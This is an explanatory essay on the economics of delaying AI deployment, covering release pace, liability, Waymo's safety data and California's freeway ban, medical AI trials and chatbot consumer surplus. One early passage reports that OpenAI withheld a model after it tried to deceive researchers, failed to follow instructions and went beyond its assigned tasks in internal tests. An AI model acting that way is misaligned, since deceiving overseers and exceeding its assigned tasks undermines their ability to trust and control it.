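By 2026 the large developers were releasing models far more often. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

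This pace suggests that developers are racing more than waiting. A developer that releases a model every two weeks has little time to find out what harm a rival's latest model has done, especially if the harm takes months to appear. But a company could release a model every two weeks and still hold each one back for six months after finishing it, so the pace of releases doesn't show how long it waits. Measuring that would require knowing when each model was ready and which rivals were close to launching something similar, and companies rarely publish such dates.

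OpenAI did hold back one model that autumn, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to reports summarised by Gangwar.

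OpenAI acted on its own tests, so this was not free-riding. The case also shows that release dates can be misleading. OpenAI's next model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, after Google had launched several Gemini models. Someone who saw only the dates might conclude that OpenAI had been waiting to see how Google's launches went.

Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to classify. Google released it on 28 October to selected users only. It immediately ranked first in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking, nine points above Google's previous model, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A company that wanted others to take the first risk would be unlikely to release the highest-ranked model to anyone before its rivals had matched it. A limited release exposes fewer people to any fault, but the company still learns from its own users rather than a rival's.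 It may also restrict access because it is short of computing power. Carbon would be evidence of free-riding only if Google delayed a wider release until a rival had successfully launched a comparable model.

### Hospitals, banks and other customers

Even if a developer releases a system promptly, patients may go without it for years because hospitals have to decide to buy it. To a patient, this delay looks the same as a late release, but the hospitals are waiting rather than the developer, and not necessarily for each other.

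*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. The model leaves out competition, but the company may still wait because better AI is coming and a system installed today may capture only part of the improvement. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a venture capital firm.

Suppose that a year's use of current AI is worth $1 million to a hospital and installing it costs $1.5 million. Next year's AI will be worth either $1 million or $3 million a year, with equal chances, and a system installed now would capture 20 percent of any improvement. If the hospital installs now, it gains $1 million this year and an average of $1.2 million next year, which leaves $0.7 million after the installation cost. If it waits, it will install next year only if the better version arrives, which gives it an even chance of gaining $1.5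 million after the cost, or $0.75 million on average. If it also ran a $0.1 million pilot while waiting, and the pilot made it 20 percent better at using AI, its average gain would rise to $0.95 million after both costs.

The table shows what happens when AI improves faster, so that next year's version is worth $2 million or $4 million, and when the installed system is easier to upgrade. Amounts are in millions of dollars over the two years.

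| Value of next year's AI | Share of improvement captured | Install now | Run a pilot | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 3 | 20% | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 or 4 | 20% | 0.90 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 1 or 3 | 80% | 1.30 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 or 4 | 80% | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Faster progress makes AI more valuable whether the hospital installs it now or waits. But if the installed system is hard to upgrade, faster progress also makes waiting much more attractive than installing now, which Tewari calls the "AI waiting paradox". Systems that are easy to upgrade would shorten this kind of delay, but an agreement among hospitals about who should go first would not, because the hospital is waiting for next year's model.

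Tewari also gives a reason to doubt that customers gain much by watching each other. A hospital has to prepare its own data, train its own staff and fit the software into its own routines, and it cannot learn all of this by observing another hospital. He cites a study of retail banks that likewise stresses how fast AI is moving and how much depends on each bank's own abilities. He also cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a widely used AI assistant appeared in late 2022. They attribute this to uncertainty and the value of waiting, which could lead firms to hold back even if they were not watching their rivals.

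A 2025 study by Cullen and colleagues, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Competing in the Dark*, tested whether news about competitors changes a firm's plans. They ran the experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms as part of a regular Bank of Italy survey. They asked firms what share of their competitors used AI or robotics, then told half of them, chosen at random, the true share among firms of similar size in the same sector. On average, the firms had guessed about 25 percentage points too low. Firms told the true share became more likely to plan to use robots by 2027, but hardly changed their plans for AI.

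If firms had been putting off AI until others tried it, learning that so many already had should have prompted some of them to start. The news had almost no effect, which is weak evidence against free-riding. The evidence is weak partly because about half of the firms already planned to use AI by 2027, so fewer were left to persuade. The news may also have had opposing effects, making some firms fear falling behind and showing others that they could soon learn from more early users. The increase in plans for robots is also ambiguous, since a firm may copy its competitors either to keep up with them or because it takes their choice as a sign that robots are profitable.

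More importantly, Cullen and colleagues told firms how many competitors used the technology, not how well it had worked for them. A hospital waiting for its peers' experience wants to know whether the X-ray software found more tumours, but few makers of such software have measured its effect on patients. Cullen and colleagues suggest that governments could speed up adoption by publishing how many firms use a technology. Their results for AI give little reason to expect much from that, and publishing how early users fared might do more.

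## Whether liability and regulation hold back useful AI

AI companies mostly seem to race rather than wait for each other, but a slow regulator or fear of lawsuits could still keep a useful system off the market. The best evidence on lawsuits comes from older industries, especially medical devices, which bring large benefits and occasionally injure people.

### What lawsuits have done to innovation

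A company that expects to pay for injuries has reason both to research safer designs and to avoid products that might hurt someone. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) tested which effect was larger among large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using the cost of liability insurance to measure the risk of being sued. Research rose with liability when that cost was low or moderate, but fell when it was very high. They estimated that, at the average cost in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent.

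This compares different companies, and those that get sued often may do more research for other reasons. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, mention their earlier study, which compares states before and after they limited doctors' liability for malpractice. Companies patented fewer medical devices after the change. A doctor who is less afraid of lawsuits has less reason to buy a device that prevents injuries, so this result also suggests that moderate liability encourages research.

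Their main study examines a case where liability did great damage. In the late 1980s, serious problems emerged with jaw implants and silicone breast implants. Vitek, the leading maker of the jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Its patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. Other suppliers became alarmed, and a growing number stopped selling materials to all implant makers, including those that made heart valves and pacemakers.

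Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. Patents by American companies also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which had better access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of faith in implants cannot explain the whole decline. The suppliers' own research did not suffer, because implants were only a small part of their business.

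In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting returned to its old level four to five years later but never exceeded it, which suggests that companies had abandoned some inventions rather than postponed them. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. They did not subtract the cost of injuries those devices might have caused.

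The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a start-up builds diagnostic software on another company's foundation model, then goes bankrupt after the software misses hundreds of tumours. The patients would have good reason to sue the model's supplier. If medical customers provided little of the supplier's revenue, it might forbid medical use, and every other diagnostic start-up using the model would lose access to it. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as fields where this is likely, because much of their innovation comes from small firms that could not pay large claims.

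However, patents measure research, and a company can patent a device that it never sells. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo studied product launches by leading device companies. After lawsuits over a type of device, companies introduced fewer new products of that type, whether or not they had been sued themselves. They introduced no fewer products of other types, and they patented as much as before. This is close to what critics of AI liability fear, since the companies kept inventing but released less. But some of the missing products may have been dangerous, and launches could also have fallen because customers had read about the lawsuits.

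### Why one liability rule can err in both directions

Courts usually make a liable company pay for the whole harm, though they can collect only what the company has. They do not set liability at L = D/(1 + C), the level that would align a developer's choice with society's.

Suppose a company must pay for all the harm it causes but has only 50 in assets, and users' surplus is again four times profit. It is considering two systems. One reads X-rays and has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would cause 20 in harm. The other is a general-purpose model with a 0.5 percent chance of contributing to a disaster that causes 10,000 in harm.

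| | X-ray software | General-purpose model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it is unsafe | 10% | 0.5% |
| Harm if it is unsafe | 20 | 10,000 |
| Liability that would give the right incentive | 4 | 2,000 |
| What the company would actually pay | 20 | 50 |
| Company's expected gain from release | −1.1 | 0.7 |
| Society's expected gain from release | 2.5 | −45 |

The company withholds the X-ray software, which would benefit society, and releases the model, which is far too dangerous. Lower liability would lead the company to release the software but would not stop it from releasing the model. Higher liability would not stop it either, because a company with assets of 50 loses the same amount whether the court orders it to pay 50 or 2,000.

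Even the richest companies face this limit. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $10 million or more, so a disaster that killed a million people would cost at least $10 trillion, which no company could pay. If the courts were no longer working, it might not even be possible to sue.

Compulsory insurance can raise the limit. If the company in the table had to insure itself for 2,000, a fair premium would be 0.5 percent of that, or 10. This is about ten times its expected profit, so it would keep the model off the market. But an insurer can set a fair premium only if it can estimate the chance of disaster, and there are no past cases to work from. Insurers can also go bankrupt. For nuclear accidents, American law requires each plant to buy private insurance and all operators to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. This raises several billion dollars more than one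 operator could pay, though the total is still capped.

Liability is better suited to ordinary injuries than to catastrophes, because a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late to change the company's decision to release a system. It is therefore consistent to think that AI companies pay too much for ordinary mistakes and to want a regulator to stop the most dangerous releases.

### How safe driverless cars had to be

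Driverless cars are the best case for testing these arguments, because their crashes can be counted and compared with those of human drivers. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, pointed out that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before and asked how many more would die while the country waited for perfect cars.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a 2017 study in which two RAND analysts, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They found that the early policy could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run in any of the futures they considered.

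If all American driving switched to cars that were 10 percent safer, about 3,500 fewer people would die each year. As long as the cars improve at least as fast on the road as they would in private tests, allowing them early saves those lives without causing more deaths later.

The calculation is less reliable if an early release can set the technology back. With the same number of deaths, a car that is 90 percent safer would save about 31,700 lives a year. If public anger over early crashes delayed that car by a year, the delay would cancel nine years of gains from the car that is 10 percent safer. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, mention two crashes that provoked such anger. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both companies' programmes shut down.

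More driving could also cancel out a small safety improvement. If cheaper rides led people to travel 11 percent further, cars that were 10 percent safer per mile would not reduce total deaths.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded city by city. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95 percent less common, roughly 3 instead of 58.

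RAND's analysts treated cars that were 75 to 90 percent safer than human drivers as nearly perfect. If injuries are a fair guide to deaths, Waymo's cars are already in that range on city streets. The argument over whether to release a car that is barely safer than a human driver is therefore much less relevant to Waymo, though it still matters for companies with less experience.

These are Waymo's own figures, and they depend partly on its methods. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, which it assumes are 32 percent of all injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent instead of 82. The figure also combines results from several years of software versions. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says the constant changes make it hard to draw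 definite conclusions.

An outside study found a similar result for injuries. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, read the crash reports that companies must send to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) summarises the study.

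| | Waymo's analysis | Study by Teoh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, to the end of 2024 |
| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| All crashes worth reporting to the police | not in the headline figures | 68% fewer |
| Source of the mileage | Waymo | Waymo |
| Roads compared | city streets, no freeways | city streets, no freeways |

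The 68 percent figure combines cities with very different results. Crashes were 76 percent rarer in Phoenix but only 35 percent rarer in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, they were 4 percent more common. Waymo's cars seem especially good at not hitting things. They rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 percent less often.

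Neither analysis provides much evidence about deaths. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to have about three fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. Even a record with no deaths would be only moderately strong evidence of a difference. Nobody outside the industry can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because they do not have to publish their mileage and do not do so in usable detail. Requiring them to publish it would cost little and let a regulator treat safe and unsafe companies differently.

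Liability does not appear to be holding Waymo back. When its car replaces a human driver, Waymo's liability for crashes replaces the driver's. A study of 25 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims and 88 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers. A taxi company that insures human drivers would pay for many more injuries over the same distance. Juries might award more against a large technology company than against an ordinary driver, but the average award would have to be about 12 times as large to cancel the whole saving.

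This advantage depends on the alternative also being liable. Human drivers must pay for the people they hit, so liability law favors a company whose cars hit fewer. A patient who has no access to a doctor has nobody to sue, so a chatbot that gives that patient medical advice creates liability where there was none. Liability is therefore more likely to hold back AI that helps people who now get no service than AI that replaces a worse service.

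### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating cars without a human driver on the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding that the service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides nationwide after some of its cars drove into construction zones. A recall report filed in June described more than a dozen such cases, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo changed its software and gradually resumed the rides from late July. Then, on 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another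 tried to get past police cars that were there to slow traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets and is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. It also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order does not apply.

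How much harm the ban does is unknown, and the 82 percent figure cannot be used to estimate it because both safety analyses leave out freeways, the only roads the ban covers. Freeways are less dangerous per mile than city streets for human drivers, so there are fewer injuries for a better driver to prevent. The harm also depends on what passengers do instead. Some will ride with a human driver, while others will take a slower Waymo through city streets and may face more risk per mile than they would have on the freeway.

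Suppose that Waymo would have driven a million freeway miles a week, that humans drove all those miles instead, and that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles there. The ban would then cause about 43 extra injury crashes a year if Waymo's cars were 82 percent safer on freeways too, and about 5 if they were only 10 percent safer. A single car that hit a road crew at full speed could do more harm than those 5 crashes combined, but probably not more than the 43. Whether the ban is too cautious therefore depends on how safe the cars are on freeways, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles there to compare.

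The DMV had some good reasons to act before anyone was hurt. The first repair had failed, so the DMV could not assume that the next one would work. All the cars run the same software, so a flaw can affect the whole fleet at once, and three cars had made the same mistake on one day. The people in danger were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in the cars. Lawsuits would have put little direct pressure on Waymo at that point, because nobody had an injury to sue over.

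The ban is also narrow. It leaves most of Waymo's service running and lets the company keep collecting data on freeways under supervision. Its weakness is that it has no timetable. Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the DMV has not said how long it will take to review the evidence. If the review lasted a year after the fault was fixed, much of that year would be avoidable delay.

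Reimer would set a much stricter standard. He thinks driverless cars have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. He may be right about what the public will accept, but as a rule for regulators this would repeat the mistake RAND warned about. A car with 82 percent fewer injury crashes is between five and six times as safe as a human driver, which is less than one order of magnitude. Keeping such cars off city streets would have meant more than 800 additional injury crashes by June 2026, if Waymo's figures are right.

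### Who is liable when a doctor uses AI

In medicine, no single company controls the whole system and pays for its mistakes, as Waymo does with its cars. When software reads an X-ray, a radiologist usually signs the report, a hospital has bought the software, and another company has made it. No general federal law divides responsibility among them, so state courts apply the ordinary rules of negligence and product liability.

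Under those rules, a doctor is negligent if they fall below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague. A doctor who follows bad advice from software can still be liable, since a competent colleague might have spotted the error. A doctor who ignores good advice is in principle not liable if colleagues without the software would have made the same decision. But jurors judge the decision knowing how the case turned out. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer.

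In one study, participants read short descriptions of lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a bleed. When the radiologist had not used AI, 56 percent sided with the patient. The share was 73 percent when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it, and 50 percent when AI had missed it too. Lung cancer cases followed the same pattern, with 79 percent siding with the patient when AI had found the tumour and 64 percent when it had not. The participants did not sit through a trial, where lawyers and expert witnesses would have argued over how often the software raises false alarms. Still, a radiologist who heard of these results would have reason to avoid the software, or to order a follow-up scan whenever it flagged anything.

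A developer's liability depends partly on how the FDA reviewed its product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a device that has passed the agency's most demanding review. They can usually sue over a device that the FDA cleared because it was similar to an existing one, and most AI devices reach the market that way. So a developer can gain protection from lawsuits by doing more tests before release, although few do. Some developers accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, for example, has promised to take responsibility for errors made by its software, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation.

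Some medical software needs no FDA review. In 2016 Congress exempted programs that only advise a doctor, if the doctor can check the reasons for the advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In January 2026 the FDA loosened its approach to programs that offer a single recommendation, which it had expected to regulate as devices. Developers can also get a plan of future changes approved in advance, so they do not have to return to the agency for every update the plan covers.

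### Whether the law is the main obstacle in hospitals

American health systems do not seem to see the law as the main barrier to adopting AI. Poon, Lemak and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, surveyed 43 of them in the autumn of 2024. When asked about barriers to adoption, 77 percent named immature AI tools, 47 percent named financial concerns and 40 percent named regulatory uncertainty. In radiology, where the FDA has to review the software, 90 percent had already deployed some AI at least partially. All the systems surveyed were working on software that writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients, which the FDA generally does not review.

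This suggests that regulation matters less than whether the products work and who pays for them. American insurers usually pay for a scan and its interpretation, but they pay nothing extra if software makes the interpretation more accurate. A hospital can profit from software that lets each radiologist read more scans, but it may lose money on software that only finds more tumours. The complaint about immature tools also fits Tewari's argument that hospitals are waiting for better versions.

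The survey may understate the effect of the law. Managers can judge only the products they are offered, so they would not notice software that a developer had dropped on its lawyers' advice. They would also probably not list the requirement that a doctor sign each report as a barrier to buying software. Yet if software could safely clear normal X-rays by itself, requiring a radiologist to look at every one would waste most of its value. Most of the health systems that answered were also large organisations with their own technical staff. Legal uncertainty might deter small hospitals more, because they cannot spread the cost of a lawyer over many sites.

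The tools have improved since 2024, which should make the other obstacles more important. Few tools have been shown to work on patients so far. If hospitals still don't use the ones that have, it will be harder to attribute this to immature technology rather than to payment or the law.

### Delay in Europe

The European Union has postponed its AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The rules include requirements for risk assessment, documentation and human oversight. They were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

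These duties have not begun, so nobody can have measured their effect on the supply of AI products. Companies may have held products back in anticipation, but those products would be hard to distinguish from ones delayed for other reasons. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that makes producers strictly liable for defective software, as they already are for other products. European developers will therefore face broader liability about a year before most of the high-risk duties apply.

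*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined how Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected Google's app store, using data on 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law caused about a third of the apps to leave the store and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. The fall in new apps was the greater loss, because many of the apps that left had few users, while some new apps always turn out to be unexpectedly popular. The study measured what users lost from having fewer apps but did not subtract what they gained in privacy.

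Privacy law has also delayed chatbots. Google did not offer Bard in the EU until July 2023, four months after its launch in the United States and Britain, because Ireland's data protection regulator had asked for more information. Europeans could use ChatGPT for most of that time, so they missed only what Bard did better than ChatGPT.

Italians also lost ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023, when OpenAI blocked it there because of objections from the country's privacy regulator. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days, then returned to normal as people found ways around the block. The drop shows that suddenly withdrawing a system can disrupt people who depend on it. It is weaker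 evidence of how much people lose from a late launch, because people who have never had a system have not arranged their work around it.

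## How much is lost when AI deployment is delayed

The loss from delaying a system is the difference between what people would get if it came out now and what they would get if it came out later. This loss is usually much smaller than the system's total value, because people get most of that value either way.

Suppose 10 percent of hospitals would use a new diagnostic system in its first year on the market, 40 percent in the second, 80 percent in the third, and all from the fourth. Assume also that a year of use by every hospital is worth 100 units.

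| Year | Benefit if released now | Benefit if released a year later | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The losses add up to 100, a full year's benefit, but only a tenth of that is lost during the year of the delay. If a better product will replace the system after two years with or without the delay, the total loss is only 40. The loss is also smaller if hospitals use the extra year to prepare and then adopt the system faster, or if they have a good substitute in the meantime. Any harm the system would do must be subtracted from the benefits in both columns.

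### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

Delay only postpones some benefits. If a company could use AI to save $1 million once, a one-year delay would cost it about $29,000 at an interest rate of 3 percent. But a patient who dies during that year loses everything the system could have done for them. A delay can therefore reduce a technology's total value only slightly and still be disastrous for particular people.

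When AI for cancer screening is delayed, some of the benefit is only postponed and some is lost for good. If radiologists miss a tumour that AI would have caught this year, they may find it at the woman's next screening, when treatment would work just as well, or it may have spread by then. Counting the tumours missed during a delay therefore overstates the number of lives lost.

### What trials of medical AI have found

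Some of the best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three analyses together.

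| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that surfaced after a clear screening ("interval cancers"), per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The software also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anything from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. That met the trial's goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20 percent.

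Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 surfaced over roughly the next two years. On these figures, some 85 percent of the extra cancers would not have come to light in that time. Later screenings might have found these cancers, or the cancers might never have caused harm, in which case treating them was unnecessary. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. That is plausible, but some invasive cancers grow so slowly that the patient dies of something else first. As Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses. The higher share of cancers found does not show that patients benefited either, because finding more harmless cancers would also raise that share.

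Sánchez describes similar evidence for colonoscopy. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 percent of patients when assisted by software and 40.4 percent without it. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer. In another study, doctors who had become used to such software found adenomas in 22.4 percent of patients when working without it, compared with 28.4 percent before it was introduced. Other changes over the period could explain the drop, but if doctors do lose skill by relying on the software, early release causes a harm that the first trial could not detect.

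The evidence is weaker for AI that advises on diagnosis and treatment. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant built into the medical records of 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers, health workers with three years of training who often work where doctors are scarce. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinical officer had the assistant and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the estimate favoured the assistant, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The effect of a delay on a million patients could therefore have been anywhere from 13,000 more treatment failures to 1,000 fewer.

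The assistant did lead to better notes and treatment plans. It cost about $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by $0.15. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which it had issued a serious warning and judged 92 percent of its advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the clinical officers followed it fully in only 20 percent of cases. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent on written cases and doctors without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Releasing such tools earlier would achieve little until clinicians learn when to rely on them.

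### What chatbots are worth to their users

Outside medicine, some of the most direct estimates come from asking people how much money they would accept to go without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offered American chatbot users a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 to give up all such tools for a month. In their latest update, the researchers estimate the consumer surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

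If every AI improvement and every new user had come a year later, Americans would have been getting benefits worth $116 billion a year in July 2026 instead of $183 billion, a loss of $67 billion a year, or a little over a third.

Delaying only the models would have reduced the surplus by less. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the number of users rose from 99 to 115 million, and the average value they put on a month's access rose from $98 to $124.50. If the number of users had grown as it did but the value had stayed at $98, the surplus in March would have been about $136 billion a year instead of $172 billion. That difference of about $37 billion may overstate the loss from delaying the models, since part of the rise in value could have come from people finding more uses for the models they already had. From March to July the average value fell slightly, and all the growth in surplus came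 from new users.

These averages depend heavily on a minority. Half of users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11. Multiplying that by the number of users gives only $16 billion a year. The 12 percent who refused even $500 account for roughly half the average, and the true average could be higher because no offer exceeded $500. Nobody had to give up chatbots, so the answers may not match what people would do.

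As with Italy's ban on ChatGPT, these figures are a better guide to what users lose when an existing chatbot is taken away than when a new one launches late, because people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued their chatbots. This suggests that when one company's chatbot is delayed, as Bard was in Europe, users lose far less than the total value of all chatbots.

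The companies would bear little of this loss. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Nordhaus (2004), who found that innovators captured only around 3 percent of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. If the same is true of AI, a company deciding whether to wait a year takes into account only about 3 percent of the total benefit lost to the delay. Under the earlier rule L = D/(1 + C), it should pay only about 3 percent of the harm it causes. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over many technologies and several decades, and a company may keep a larger share while its product is new.

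### Slow use of systems already released

People miss some of the benefits of AI because of slow adoption rather than late release. In Sweden, many regions have started using AI in breast screening, but others have not. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that starting requires little more than adding software to existing systems. Faster releases would not help women in regions that have yet to adopt the AI already available.

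The same problem may explain why AI has had so little visible effect on the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026), a former White House economic adviser, calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, but this increase comes from spending on AI, not from using it. It should not count as a benefit lost when a release is delayed, especially as some of the money and workers would otherwise have built something else.

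Chatbots can produce a large consumer surplus and still have a small effect on GDP, because most people pay little or nothing for them and GDP leaves out what people get for free. The $183 billion is also only about half a percent of American GDP.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and they attribute the recent rise in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. Brynjolfsson disagrees, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He points to strong growth at the end of 2025, despite the government cutting its count of new jobs by about 403,000. Producing more with fewer workers would suggest higher productivity, but the growth could also have come from spending on data centres.

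In July 2026 Furman told the Chinese outlet Yicai that perhaps a tenth of firms had worked out how to get large gains from AI, and that most had not yet used it on a large scale. He thought the economy was using only a small part of what existing models could do. A firm that has yet to make full use of existing models would lose little at first if the next one came a year late. If its own reorganisation is holding it back, it may never notice the delay. But if it is waiting for a better model before it starts, like the hospital in Tewari's example, the delay postpones both its start and any gains that follow.

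### Faster discovery and the wait for a treatment

Carollo and colleagues think AI is already speeding up research, and cite work on proteins and the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, but a new drug still has to go through trials, and a company has to learn to manufacture it.

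Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with four spent on discovery and laboratory work and eight on everything else. AI that doubled the speed of discovery and laboratory work would cut the total to ten years. Even if AI made that work instantaneous, patients would still wait eight years.

Now suppose the AI comes out a year late. Researchers would do a quarter of the discovery work unaided in that year and the rest in another 18 months, so they would finish after two and a half years instead of two. A one-year delay in the AI would therefore delay the drug by six months. In general, if AI makes discovery m times as fast, a delay of d years holds up a project that is just starting by

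d(1 − 1/m) years.

Nobody would notice the loss for ten years, but it would be permanent for patients who died during those extra six months.

Even this may overstate the loss. If trials are short of patients or staff, a drug discovered six months earlier may wait six months longer to be tested. The formula also leaves out the choice of better drugs to test, which could be AI's larger contribution. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to two in ten, the same trials would produce twice as many treatments. A year without that improvement could harm patients far more than a slower start to discovery.

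### What customers lose when all development slows

Slowing all of the most advanced AI would affect far more people than delaying one product. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimates what customers would lose, starting from the 18-month takeoff and 75 percent chance of catastrophe in the earlier model of racing labs.

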